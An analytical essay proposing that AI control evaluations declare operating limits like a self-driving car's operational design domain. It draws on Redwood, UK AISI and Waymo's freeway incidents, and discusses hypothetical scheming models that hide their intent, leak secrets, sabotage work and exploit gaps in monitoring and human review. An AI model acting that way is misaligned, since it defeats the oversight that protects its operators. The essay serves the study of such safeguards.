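# Stating the limits of AI control evaluations: the operational design domain as a model

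## What a control evaluation claims and what an operating domain is

In AI safety research, a control evaluation tests whether the safeguards around an AI system would hold if the system were deliberately working against the people who run it. An operational design domain (ODD), a concept from road vehicles, is the set of conditions under which an automated system is designed to work. For a self-driving car, these might be dry motorways, in daylight, below a certain speed. A control evaluation produces a number using particular testers, particular tasks, and particular tools available to the model. Should whoever publishes that number also declare the conditions under which it holds, as carmakers do for their vehicles, and state what would invalidate it?

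Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, published the first demonstration of a control evaluation in December 2023. Redwood's *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled* made the general argument for control in January 2024.

### How the test works

Developers can train a model to behave well, but Redwood Research argued that in 2024 they could not tell a well-intentioned model from a scheming one, which behaves well in tests to get the chance to do harm later. A control evaluation assesses what a model is able to do, whatever its motives. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Internal Monitoring and Control Interventions* (2025) quotes Google DeepMind's version of the control claim, which requires the risk to be low enough for safe deployment even if the model were trying to undermine human control.

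Developers begin by deciding which of their models could plausibly be scheming. They count a model as trusted if it is too weak to scheme. All other models are untrusted, and the evaluators assume they are hostile. A blue team then writes down the control measures to be tested, which are safeguards such as monitoring, restricted permissions and human review. A red team studies those measures and looks for ways a hostile model could cause some specified harm. It then builds a stand-in for the hostile model, usually by prompting the real untrusted model or training it further to carry out the attack as well as it can. The evaluators run the stand-in in a simulated deployment with the control measures in place, give it tasks that offer a real opportunity for harm, and count how often it causes harm despite the measures.

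*AI Control Safety Cases* (Korbak, 2025), a talk on work at the UK AI Security Institute, gives a worked example. An AI agent writes software inside a company, with access to the internet and to some of the company's secrets. The harm is a leak of those secrets, and the claim is that the probability of a leak is at most 1% with the control measures in place. The evaluators run the red team's stand-in through a trial deployment and scale its success rate up to the size of the real deployment. Attempts that are caught do not count against the measures. Redwood Research treats catching the model as a win, because a developer who has caught a model attempting sabotage is in a very different position from one who only suspects it might.

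Evaluators then treat the red team's success rate as an upper bound on the risk in use, and everything else in the argument depends on this step. The stand-in was trying to do harm, which the real model may not be, and the red team used the best attack it could find. So if the real model is no better at attacking than the red team, and if it does similar work to that in the test under the same control measures, it should succeed no more often than the stand-in did. Each of these conditions can fail, and the 2025 control safety case sets them out formally.

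Control evaluations extend the dangerous-capability evaluations that AI developers already run. A dangerous-capability evaluation checks whether a model can do some harmful thing at all. A control evaluation checks whether it can cause harm despite a given set of safeguards, so an ordinary capability test is the special case with no safeguards. Because a control result depends on the model and everything around it, it transfers less reliably to a new setting than a capability result, which depends mostly on the model. In *Next Steps for Control Safety Cases*, another talk from the UK institute, Soto points out that any real deployment will differ in many small ways from the research papers, so its developers have to test their own set-up.

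### Worst case and failure rate

Functional safety, the engineering discipline behind protective systems in cars, trains and chemical plants, developed around a different problem, that of parts wearing out. Engineers measure how often a relay or sensor fails, use such rates to calculate how often the whole system will fail, and compare the result with a ceiling. In American civil aviation, the ceiling for failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing is one in a billion per flight-hour (cited in Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*). Engineers treat software separately. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) explains that software faults are systematic, meaning that they are in the design and can be removed only by changing the design or something like it. Standards such as IEC 61508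 for industrial systems and ISO 26262 for road vehicles therefore set levels of rigor for developing software, rather than requiring developers to measure how often it fails.

A scheming model would choose when to fail, unlike a worn relay or a software bug, so the usual reliability calculations can mislead. Suppose a model does a million tasks and sabotages one. A failure rate of one in a million would be excellent for an ordinary component, but it is worthless as assurance if the model chose the task on which sabotage mattered most. Redundancy also provides less protection. If two valves each stick once in a thousand uses, independently, both will stick together about once in a million uses. Two copies of a hostile model may fail together deliberately, so their failure rates can't be multiplied in the same way.

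A control evaluation estimates how often harm would follow if the model were hostile and used the best attack anyone had found. It does not average over ordinary behaviour or account for how likely the model is to be hostile. Redwood Research took this approach from corporate security, where a serious company assumes that some of its employees are compromised and takes precautions that keep its core secrets safe anyway. Khlaaf distinguishes safety, which protects the world from a system, from security, which protects a system from hostile outsiders. Control does not fit neatly into either category, because the system is itself the attacker.

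A control evaluation is pessimistic about the model's motives, but on skill, tasks and tools it is only as pessimistic as the red team and the test environment made it. Redwood Research roughly estimated that where a control evaluation directly puts the risk of catastrophe below 1% if the models are scheming, the real figure is probably more like 5% to 20%, because the evaluation itself may have gone wrong. Those percentages are judgements, not measurements. If they are roughly right, most of the remaining risk lies in the conditions of the test, and very little in the failures counted during it.

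Some supporters of control evaluations want to make them less pessimistic. Korbak argued in March 2025 that the models of the day were incompetent schemers, and that guarding against the best attacks known to humans would burden developers with needlessly expensive measures. He wants the red team to be only slightly stronger than the model. Soto has a similar worry about red teams training their stand-in to have a skill the real model plainly lacks. Redwood Research's *Thoughts on the conservative assumptions in AI control* grants that conservative assumptions have to stop somewhere, or planning becomes impossible. These arguments are sensible, but a test that fits the red team closely to today's model needs many more stated limits than one that gives the attacker every advantage, and somebody has to notice when the model changes.

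### Domain, envelope and case

*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) adopts the usual definition of an ODD from driving. The definition covers environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions, and the presence or absence of certain kinds of traffic and road. ODDs can also be used outside driving. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on railway applications, describes a model for finding defects in photographs of welds. Experts specified that it must handle photographs with a set brightness, a rotation between −30° and +30°, and a piece no more than 5 millimetres out of position. Nobody has properly evaluated the model outside those bounds.

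A declared domain also lets testers measure how much they have covered. Without one, they can't say what share of possible situations they have tested, because nobody can list every situation that a car will encounter on the road or that an AI agent will encounter in a military headquarters. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) suggests borrowing the approach used for automated driving, in which testers declare an operating space, sample it in a structured way and claim coverage of that space only.

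The validity envelope is the narrower set of conditions under which the evidence supports an evaluation's conclusion, whatever the designers intended. If every test photograph of a weld had been taken within 10° of level, the ODD would still extend to 30°, but the validity envelope would stop at 10°. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) lists three requirements for any inference from test to use: a sample large enough to tell a signal from noise, test inputs that represent the real ones, and grounds for thinking that the system did more than learn to pass the test. The validity envelope includes only conditions in which all three are met.

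A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. British nuclear regulation formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). The standard definition, which the paper repeats, requires safety "for a given application in a given operating environment", so a safety case has bounds by definition. Feakins and colleagues complain that AI developers have borrowed the term without the practices that go with it, above all keeping the argument up to date from first design to decommissioning. This matters for control evaluations because their results supply evidence for a safety case and can go out of date while the case stays in force.

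### Five candidate limits

A car's operating domain has obvious dimensions, such as weather, speed and type of road. Nobody has settled what they should be for a control evaluation. Five candidates seem worth testing:

- The capability gap is the difference in relevant skill between the red team and the model it stands in for. An apprentice's failure to pick a lock is poor evidence about a master burglar.
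- Task types are the kinds of work on which the evaluators tried out the control measures. A licence to drive a car does not cover a lorry.
- Affordances are whatever the system is able to touch or use: tools, permissions, network access, memory, other agents. A good reference for a cleaner who works in the lobby means less once somebody hands over the key to the safe.
- Deployment scale is how many tasks, copies and hours of use the conclusion has to cover. A courier that loses one parcel in 10,000 suits a village shop, but a warehouse sending out a million parcels a day would lose a hundred of them daily.
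- The point at which capability growth defeats the method is where no available red team can stand in for the model any longer. A teacher can mark a pupil's proofs until the pupil outgrows the teacher, and marking more slowly does not help after that.

Advocates of control acknowledge that it has a capability limit. Redwood Research wrote that control will not work for arbitrarily powerful AI. Korbak argued that, without a research breakthrough, nobody can make a control safety case for a superintelligent model, because human red teams would miss attacks the model could find.

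The same list shows where the comparison with driving may break down. Unlike the rain a car drives through, a hostile model might search for gaps in its operating domain. Skill at sabotage also can't be read off an instrument the way a car's speed can. Drawing boundaries at all is hard for general-purpose systems, which customers adapt and build into other products. Ziosi and colleagues list this among the field's open problems.

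### Who has come closest

The closest idea to an operational design domain appeared early in the control literature as the "design basis", a term from reliability engineering. Writers on control evaluations proposed that a set of control measures should come with a stated range of conditions, that evaluators should test the most pessimistic conditions in that range, and that use outside it should require a new evaluation. The plate in a lift, for example, gives its maximum load. The manufacturer has to show that the lift is safe up to that load, and the owner has to keep within it. In the nuclear industry, as *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025) explains, the design basis is the worst-case set of environmental challenges that a system must address. That definition arguably suits a hostile model better than a list of weather conditions does.

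In 2023 Khlaaf proposed ODDs for general-purpose AI, though her proposal did not address a hostile model. She argued that the number of possible uses had made the risks of such AI impossible to assess. She pointed out that aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design and have no procedure for approving a "generic" vehicle. Her domains would record the application, the people involved, the ways harm could occur, the protected groups affected and the assets at stake. Her headings do not include an adversary's skill or the volume of use. In August 2024 UK AISI, where Korbak and Soto later worked on control, briefly listed "Observational" (presumably a slip for "Operational") design domains among the structured methods for AI safety cases.

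Two works from 2026 come closer to the idea of a conclusion that expires. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) gives AI agents an ODD and holds that any action outside it "invalidates all downstream guarantees", even if the agent is physically able to take that action. One of its examples is a robot that could navigate a crowded hospital corridor but is barred from it by hospital policy at certain hours. These guarantees concern an agent's conduct, and no red team tests them.

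Barrett and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, examined Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming. The reviewers could not tell whether "the model" included its tools and long-term memory, or whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or a company of about 185,000 people. They asked developers to describe the system and its surroundings, justify how long a safety case stays valid, and state what observed behaviour would make it invalid. Justifying the duration is especially important because, as they noted, a developer will be working to build many of the capabilities that would undermine the case. These requests nearly specify a validity envelope, but they concern a claim that the model is too weak to do harm, whereas control evaluations are meant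 for models that may be strong enough.

None of these works proposes an operational design domain for control evaluations in those words, and no other publication appears to. Without direct literature, the proposal has to be tested against cases where people have already tried to set limits on a safety claim, or failed to.

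## How automated driving states and enforces an operating domain

Regulators took their idea of an ODD from SAE J3016, a vocabulary for automated driving published by the engineering society SAE International. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles in the EU, copies the definition almost word for word. *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, by Ryan and McDermid, safety researchers at the University of York, quotes the original, which defines an ODD for a driving system "or feature thereof". A car can therefore have several ODDs, such as one for a feature that drives in motorway queues and another for a feature that parks.

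J3016 also sorts automation into levels from 0 to 5, and the upper levels differ in what happens at the edge of the domain. A level 3 system drives itself inside its domain but needs a person ready to take over. A level 4 system, such as a robotaxi, has to bring itself to a safe stop without help. A level 5 system has no domain limit and can drive wherever a competent person could. According to a regulatory text on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of law, drivers may stop paying attention only at level 3 and above, because these systems can manage every situation reasonably expected within their ODD without the driver's input. An ODD therefore also commits the manufacturer to handling the conditions it lists, so a system whose ODD includes rain has to cope with whatever rain can reasonably be expected to bring.

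### Writing the domain down

The British Standards Institution published a checklist of ODD attributes, PAS 1883, in 2020, and an international standard, ISO 34503, followed in 2023. Both group the attributes under three headings. Scenery covers the area, the type of road, its lanes and surface, junctions, tunnels, and temporary structures such as roadworks. Environmental conditions include wind, rain, snow, fog, smoke, light, and the quality of radio and satellite signals. Dynamic elements include other road users, traffic density, special vehicles such as ambulances, and the speed of the automated vehicle itself. The manufacturer fills in the values under these headings.

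Here is a short ODD for an imaginary robotaxi service in a medium-sized city. The last column lists how the vehicle detects each limit, which an ODD does not have to include.

| Attribute | Inside the domain | Outside the domain | How the vehicle can tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | 60 square kilometres of mapped streets | Everywhere else, including private car parks | Satellite position and map |
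| Roads | Paved streets with limits up to 70 km/h | Motorways, unpaved roads, long tunnels | Map |
| Roadworks | One lane coned off, another open in the same direction | Roads closed to traffic; workers directing vehicles by hand | Cameras, laser ranging, notices from the city |
| Weather | Dry, or rain up to 5 mm an hour | Snow, ice, standing water, thick fog | Rain sensor, cameras, forecast |
| Light | Daylight; night on lit streets | Night on unlit streets | Cameras and map |
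| Other road users | Cars, cyclists, pedestrians, passing emergency vehicles | Police or fire crews controlling the road | Cameras and microphones |
| Own speed | Up to 65 km/h | Anything faster | Wheel sensors |

The car can check the conditions in the first two rows almost entirely from its map. Rain is harder to detect but still measurable. To recognize roadworks and emergency vehicles, the car has to interpret a scene using the same kind of machine learning whose limits the ODD is meant to contain. The car can enforce a boundary only as reliably as it can detect it, and detection is weakest for some of the most dangerous boundaries in the table.

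Any such list also leaves out some conditions, and this one does not mention hail, a marathon or a flock of sheep. The service can treat unlisted conditions as allowed, which is the permissive reading, or as forbidden, which is the restrictive one. The restrictive reading is safer, but a taxi that stopped for every unlisted condition would stop too often to be useful. Anyone who publishes the limits of a control evaluation faces the same choice about, for example, a tool that was not connected to the model during red teaming.

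### From the domain to the tests

According to Ryan and McDermid, the ODD determines which data engineers use to train the car's machine learning and which parameters they vary when they check it. It also largely determines the hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby point out in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024) that a developer can make assurance easier by narrowing the domain, for example to freeways or traffic jams, which are simpler than city streets.

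Testers turn the attributes into scenarios, such as a cyclist overtaking on a wet street at night beside a coned-off lane. An ODD with seven attributes and only four values for each has 4⁷, or 16,384, combinations, not counting the different ways the cyclist could move. So testers sample the combinations, concentrating on those that look dangerous or lie close to a boundary, and run most of the sample in simulation. The results go into the safety case as evidence that the vehicle copes with its declared domain.

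The United Nations' new rules for automated driving follow this sequence. A forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) adopted them in June 2026, and UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls them the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. They consist of a global technical regulation and a parallel UN Regulation for countries that approve vehicle types before sale. Manufacturers must run an audited safety management system over the whole life of the driving system, and show that their test environments are credible and that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The system must drive at least as well as a competent human. After sale, manufacturers must monitor its performance and report on it.

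The session reports collected in UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describe the rules as relying more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, explains that the draft global regulation requires a manufacturer to describe its operational design domain (ODD), including geography, roads, weather, light and other road users, and to validate the system for that scope. The rules do not yet include a common scheme for describing an ODD. *ADS IWG*, from the Informal Working Group on Automated Driving Systems, lists an "ODD description taxonomy" in its plans for later work, among the items missing from the first versions. Two manufacturers could therefore both comply and still publish domains that can't be compared line by line.

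Foretellix, a company that sells testing software, argues in *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* that the UN Regulation, numbered 185 in draft, requires measured coverage of scenarios across the ODD and does not accept miles driven as evidence. Foretellix has a commercial interest in that reading, but the principle is sound, because a million miles on dry roads reveal little about ice. The regulation is not yet in force. A United Nations (2026) notification dated 30 July gives member countries six months to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do.

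### Leaving the domain

A written ODD protects people only if the vehicle can tell when it is leaving that domain. Bloomfield and Rushby require the perception system to recognise whether the vehicle is in a permitted domain, with separate assurance that it does so accurately enough. When the vehicle detects that it is leaving, it may switch to a more cautious mode if it has one designed for the new conditions. Otherwise it has to give up driving.

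At level 3, the automated system hands over to the driver. The older UN rules for automated lane-keeping normally allow the driver at least ten seconds to respond before the car begins stopping by itself. At level 4, nobody is waiting to take over, so the vehicle has to reach what J3016 calls a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that reduces the chance of a crash when the trip cannot go on. The car may pull onto the shoulder, or stop in its lane if it can do no better.

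The new UN texts use the term "mitigated risk condition" instead, which is more accurate because a car standing in a live lane has hardly minimised the risk. Manufacturers must report a failure to reach this condition when it was necessary. SAE's *ADS* (2026), a proposal sent to the UN drafters in April, noted that the draft does not require manufacturers to report a car that stops in an unsafe place or gets into conflicts with other traffic on the way.

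Operators of AI agents would need a safe way to stop them, equivalent to a car pulling onto the hard shoulder. Halting an agent is safe only if its unfinished work is safe to leave. An agent interrupted halfway through moving a hospital's records to a new system may leave both the old and new systems unusable. A statement that a control result lapses under certain conditions should therefore also specify what the operator does when those conditions occur.

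Widening a domain takes longer than leaving one. The developer tests in the new conditions with a trained person at the wheel, collects evidence, revises the safety case and then asks the regulator for permission. The lane-keeping rules, for example, originally capped speed at 60 km/h. The UN later raised the cap to 130 km/h, but each manufacturer still had to get approval for its own system at the higher speed.

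### Waymo and the closed freeways

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, expanded its operating domain, restricted it and prepared to expand it again in about a year. In 2025 it extended its driverless service to freeways around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix, and later to Miami and Austin. On 18 May 2026 some of its cars drove into active construction zones on Californian freeways, and Waymo stopped its freeway rides. In June it filed a federal recall report describing more than a dozen incursions into closed work zones (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). As part of the recall it updated the software to handle closures and construction better, and at the end of July the cars were about to return to Bay Area freeways (Barmann, 2026, *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*).

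On 5 November, three Waymo vehicles entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another Waymo tried to get around California Highway Patrol cars on Interstate 280. The officers were running a traffic break, in which patrol cars hold back traffic in all the lanes behind them. Potter describes footage of one officer swerving in front of the robotaxi to slow it down.

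On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) restricted both of Waymo's relevant permits, for carrying passengers and for driverless testing, as MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reported. The department called the freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety". Its spokesman told the San Francisco broadcaster KQED (*Hazard to Public Safety*) that the incidents had come after earlier restrictions and corrective actions. Waymo replied that the encounters on Route 101 had caused no injuries or collisions, and described the episodes elsewhere as largely isolated (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026).

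The order applied only in California, but Waymo suspended freeway rides in all five of its freeway markets while it evaluated their performance. This was sensible, because a weakness in recognising closures probably isn't limited to one state. The company kept driving as normal on surface streets and continued testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, which lets it gather evidence without relying on the software alone to protect people.

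If the closed lanes were outside Waymo's operating domain, the cars crossed its boundary without stopping. If handling closures was part of the domain, the cars failed at something the company had undertaken to do. Road workers behind the cones are in the same danger in both cases. The DMV's conditions for reopening fit the second reading better, because the department, Potter reports, wants proof that the system can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

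The DMV then drew a much cruder boundary, barring Waymo from all freeways, including those with no roadworks. The cars had repeatedly entered closed work zones, and a rule against entering them depends on the car recognising one. A freeway ban needs only a map, and any passer-by with a phone can record a violation. AI developers may face a similar trade-off. If a developer can't measure whether a model has become more capable than its red team, the developer may have to settle for a limit it can check, such as removing the model's network access.

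*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports the company's finding that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles. That figure and the DMV's complaint can both be right, because an average over a whole domain can hide a high failure rate in one part of it. Suppose a fleet drives ten million freeway miles and meets a closed work zone once every 100,000 miles, or 100 times in all. If it drives into 12 of them without hitting anyone, its injury-crash record doesn't change, even though it failed at 12% of closures. A control evaluation that reports one success rate across many kinds of task has the same weakness.

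The July restart should worry anyone who hopes to copy the method. The company had followed the prescribed order by finding the problem, withdrawing the service, changing the software and then resuming. Just over three months later its cars were driving into closures again, so whatever evidence supported the restart was not enough for the condition that had caused the withdrawal.

### The domain on paper and the domain in the machine

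Ryan and McDermid argued in 2024 that engineers put too much faith in the written ODD, because it records conditions that people find difficult, such as fog and heavy rain. A neural network works on arrays of numbers, and things that seem unremarkable to a human may confuse it. In one of their examples, an image-recognition program mistakes street art on a building for a bus. Another is the death of a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, in a scene that no ordinary list of road types and weather would have marked as unusual. An automated test car hit a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The system kept changing its classification of her, lost track of her path each time and failed to warn the distracted safety driver.

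This mismatch matters less in older engineering. A pump has a temperature range that a thermometer can check, and a human operator understands the surroundings much as the designer did and will notice when something is off. Ryan and McDermid argue that neither safeguard holds with machine learning. Adding detail to the written ODD, or more training data, would at best "plug a few more holes", and might make the engineers overconfident.

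They want engineers to use the human ODD for the first design, then investigate the trained system to find where it really works. Gaps between the human ODD and the system's real limits would show where to add protection elsewhere in the vehicle and what the detectors should watch for. Engineers would retrain the system only for gaps that are dangerous and that no other measure handles better, because each round of training can move the real boundary again while the document stays the same.

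This short position paper gives two examples and no experiment, and Ryan and McDermid say they are unsure how feasible the investigation would be. The objection still applies to control evaluations with little change. "Writing software" is a natural category for the person who lists an evaluation's tasks, but it may not fit the model, whose skill at hiding a flaw could vary a good deal between two programming languages or project sizes. Evaluators who tested only one language or size and declared the limit as "software" would then have drawn their envelope too wide, and they could not tell this from the label.

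Bloomfield and Rushby start from a different problem, which is that safeguards can be too crude for the whole domain. They trust the AI as little as possible and surround it with simpler guards that conventional engineering can assure, an approach close to AI control. In a car, the final guard might be a radar that triggers emergency braking when something is in the way. If one such guard must cover every kind of driving, it will brake too often and sometimes too late.

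Their remedy is to divide the domain into "micro-ODDs", a term they credit to earlier work, and give each its own guard. Forward radar with emergency braking may suit dense traffic, while longer-range cameras with gentler slowing would work better on a highway. A detector identifies the car's current micro-ODD and selects the matching guard. The boundaries depend on what each guard can reliably sense and need not match a standards body's categories. This partly answers Ryan and McDermid, because the description of the domain is based on the guard's abilities.

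Enforcing the operating domain then depends on the detector. Bloomfield and Rushby consider it conceivable that the detector's job is simple enough for engineers to do without AI, but they have not demonstrated this. Waymo's experience in November suggests that it can be hard to tell whether a freeway is open.

Micro-ODDs suggest that control evaluations should report a separate result for each set of operating conditions instead of a single verdict. A developer could publish one result for an agent that edits documentation under light monitoring and another for an agent that changes live systems under human review, each with its own red-team evidence. The rule for switching between them should use facts the developer controls, such as which permissions are active, because a hostile model, unlike a car, might have a reason to influence which oversight it is under.

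### Khlaaf's domains for general-purpose AI

Khlaaf proposed ODDs for general-purpose AI because, she wrote, most audits of algorithms examine a system's general properties and ignore where it will operate. But a risk combines how likely a hazard is with how severe it would be, and both depend on the setting. A wrong drug dose matters little in a pub quiz but could be fatal on a hospital ward. Without an operating envelope, an assessor therefore has nothing definite to assess. She compares this with self-driving, where a system's safety on a highway in clear weather shouldn't be taken as evidence of its safety on city streets or in storms.

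Her remedy is to assess each intended use separately, guided by an ODD with five categories. The right-hand column below compares these categories with the limits a control evaluation might need.

| Khlaaf's category | What it records | Use for a control evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Application or domain | The field of use, from law and finance to defence and critical infrastructure | Close to task types, though much broader |
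| Users and agents | The people involved, including data owners, end users and the human in the loop | Covers the human reviewers among the control measures |
| Vector | The routes by which harm can arise or spread: sensors, data, the model, software, interfaces, deployment | Overlaps with affordances |
| Protected characteristics | The groups a system could harm unequally, by age, disability, race and so on | Little direct use |
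| Assets | What the organisation could lose: computing power, data, tools, staff, money | Names what sabotage would damage |

The assessor works through every category, even where no risk is apparent, and scores each hazard by multiplying its probability by its severity. Because developers often cite human oversight without explaining what the human is supposed to do, Khlaaf divides the "human in the loop" into nine possible roles. The roles come from earlier work and include "warm body". A control evaluation that relies on human review could use the list unchanged.

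Bloomfield and Rushby support her main argument for a different reason. They write that engineers can predict the hazards of a system with a specific function, but would have to consider every function and every environment for a general-purpose model. A narrow purpose can also remove hazards. For example, a medical adviser does not need to answer questions about chemical weapons. The practical objection is that companies market these models as general-purpose. A developer whose customers put one model to thousands of uses can hardly write an assessment for each, and would probably have to leave many assessments to customers who know far less about the model.

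She does not use "agents" or "escape its designated safety envelope" to describe a system that works against its overseers. The "agents" in the second category are people, and a system that may "escape its designated safety envelope" is one that stops behaving as intended once conditions change, as a car might in snow. The security threats she counts as one kind of hazard come from outsiders who might damage or manipulate the model. Her scoring would also need a probability that the model turns hostile, which a control evaluation does not estimate.

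She invites users to add their own categories to her taxonomy, so someone could add one for the skill of a hostile model. It would be hard to fill in, because neither her taxonomy nor the driving standards have a unit for an opponent's ability. Security certification is a better precedent for this, since its evaluators state how strong an attacker a product has withstood.

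## The control safety case of 2025 and the conditions it depends on

*A sketch of an AI control safety case*, published in January 2025 by Tomek Korbak, Joshua Clymer and three co-authors, sets out the steps that lead from a red-team test to a decision to deploy. It argues that a hypothetical AI agent working inside a company will not leak the company's secrets. Its claims are specific enough to rewrite as attributes of an operating domain, and doing so shows what the argument leaves open.

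### From one leak to four claims

The agent writes software, and the 1% target described earlier applies to it. It runs its code in a sandbox (a sealed-off environment) and has access to secrets, including the code for the company's most advanced model. Korbak assumes that a monitor scores each action for suspicion and that a person can review suspicious ones. The monitor is another copy of the agent's model, so the developer can't trust it either.

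The conclusion rests on two claims, that the company is willing to accept the leak probability the evaluators estimated and that this estimate is an upper bound on the real risk. In Korbak's version, the upper bound depends on three more claims: that the developer deploys the same control measures the evaluators tested, that the red team is as effective as a real scheming model would be, and that the evaluators extrapolate conservatively from the trial to the full deployment.

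Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues (2025), in *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI*, reuse this argument for an AI that manipulates a company's staff. They add a separate claim that the safeguards work at least as well in deployment as in the test. This claim should be separate because a developer can deploy exactly the safeguards it tested and still find that they work less well on live systems.

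### The argument as an inequality

Let R(attacker, setting, measures) be the probability of at least one leak over the whole deployment, for a given attacker, in a given setting, against given control measures. Let E be the evaluators' estimate, T the highest risk the developer will accept, and m the safety margin, which is slack left between the two to absorb error. The argument is then:

R(model, real, deployed) ≤ R(red team, real, deployed) = R(red team, real, tested) ≤ R(red team, test, tested) ≤ E ≤ T − m

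Each step swaps something nobody has observed for something closer to the test, and each swap needs a condition.

| Step | Condition that supports it |
|---|---|
| Swap the model for the red team | The red team attacks at least as well as the model could |
| Swap the deployed measures for the tested ones | The developer deploys what the evaluators tested and keeps it running |
| Swap the real setting for the test setting | The test setting is no easier to defend than the real one |
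| Swap the risk in the test setting for an estimate | The evaluators extrapolate conservatively from a sample of tasks to the whole deployment |
| Compare the estimate with the limit | The estimate plus the margin is no higher than the accepted risk |

The evaluators observe very little of this chain. They derive E from watching the red team's stand-in model attack a sample of test tasks. They have not seen the real model attack, and they usually have not run the red team against live systems, where it might do the damage they fear.

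Evaluators can make the test harder for the safeguards than deployment will be. Dassanayake and colleagues suggest leaving some of the real safeguards out of the test or giving the attacker tools it will not have in deployment. They also suggest telling the red team how the control measures work. Each of these raises the measured risk, which makes the bound more credible but also harder to meet.

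A reviewer who is 95% sure of each of the four conditions the upper bound depends on should be only about 81% sure that all four hold (0.95⁴), if the doubts are independent. That leaves a 19% chance that the estimate is not an upper bound. Even then a leak might not happen, but the 19% figure helps explain why Redwood Research could guess that the real risk was 5% to 20% when the measured risk was below 1%.

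### What a margin can absorb

Suppose the developer accepts a 1% chance of a leak and the evaluators estimate 0.4%. The margin is 0.6 percentage points, and the conclusion holds as long as the evaluation understated the risk by no more than a factor of 2.5. Dassanayake and colleagues allow a developer to rely on a margin like this if the real work might become different from the test during deployment.

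Adding a margin works when the test tasks are somewhat easier to guard than the real ones, but not when the test left out a whole kind of task. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* gives an extreme case, in which harm occurs only in situations that almost never come up in the test but make up nearly all of the real work. Even a perfect test result then sets no upper limit on the real risk, and only a margin covering the whole scale would be enough. Evaluators therefore need an assumption linking the test tasks to the real ones before they can say how large the margin should be.

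A developer who starts with a weak model and a wide margin will be tempted to keep the same safeguards as the model improves, since the measured risk is still under the limit. Doing so shrinks the margin, even though the evaluation errors it was meant to cover have not become any smaller.

### The conditions as attributes of a domain

The table below presents the leak example as an operating domain. The third column shows whether Korbak's account specifies each attribute.

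| Attribute | Value in the example | Stated or left open | A change that would cross the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Secrets reach the public internet | Stated | The company starts to worry about sabotage as well |
| Capability gap | The model attacks no better than the red team | Stated as a claim, with no measured ceiling | A more capable model |
| Task types | Software engineering | Named as a single category | Research planning, advice to managers |
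| Affordances | Sandbox, internet, some secrets | Stated | A new tool or wider permissions |
| Control measures | Monitoring and human review | Stated, and required to stay the same | A cheaper monitor, fewer reviewers |
| Deployment scale | The size of the actual deployment | Needed for the estimate, but without a figure | More copies or more tasks than the estimate assumed |
| Continuity | How long one copy runs and what it remembers | Left open | Long-term memory, longer sessions |
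| People | Engineers who instruct the agent, reviewers who check it | Left open | Staff with more authority or less training |
| Expiry | The date or event that ends the conclusion | Left open | Nothing defined |

Even where Korbak states a value, he presents it as part of the scenario and does not say how changing it would affect the conclusion. For example, the list of tools describes the agent on the day of the test. If the company connects the agent to the payroll system six months later, the reader has to work out that the third step of the inequality no longer has any support.

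The continuity row comes from Clymer. In Redwood Research's *Takeaways from sketching a control safety case*, he writes that control is workable largely because untrusted AI systems are "time-bound". An agent that starts afresh every few hours and can pass little to other copies is less able to carry out a long plan. The result therefore depends on regular resets and restrictions on communication, which the developer can check directly, unlike the capability gap.

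Keeping the control measures the same takes effort too. Soto warns that employees may carelessly or deliberately skip part of the procedure, and that a misaligned model would notice and exploit the gap. He wants evaluators to check whether the other safeguards still hold when one fails. Evaluators could then state in the domain, for example, that the result holds if the monitor is down for an hour but not if human review is lost.

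The nearest published request for such a list is in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Its reviewers ask for "validity boundaries", expressed as a model version, a deployment context and capability thresholds, together with triggers for a new assessment. Google DeepMind had limited its case to immediate successors of the model within four months, a limit the reviewers found informal and not tied to anything measurable. They also modelled the whole system as eleven components, including its memory, permissions, monitors and human reviewers. DeepMind's evaluations had tested only one of these, the language model. That focus is understandable in an inability case but harder to justify in a control safety case, which relies on most of the other components as safeguards.

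### Why a coding result may not carry over

"Software engineering" is probably the least settled entry in the table, although it looks the most settled. An evaluation can test an attack only if its tasks offer an opportunity for that attack. Clymer found that the right tasks depend heavily on the particular attack and safeguard, down to the type of file an attack would use. A test built around leaks therefore provides little evidence about sabotage, even when both would happen in the same codebase.

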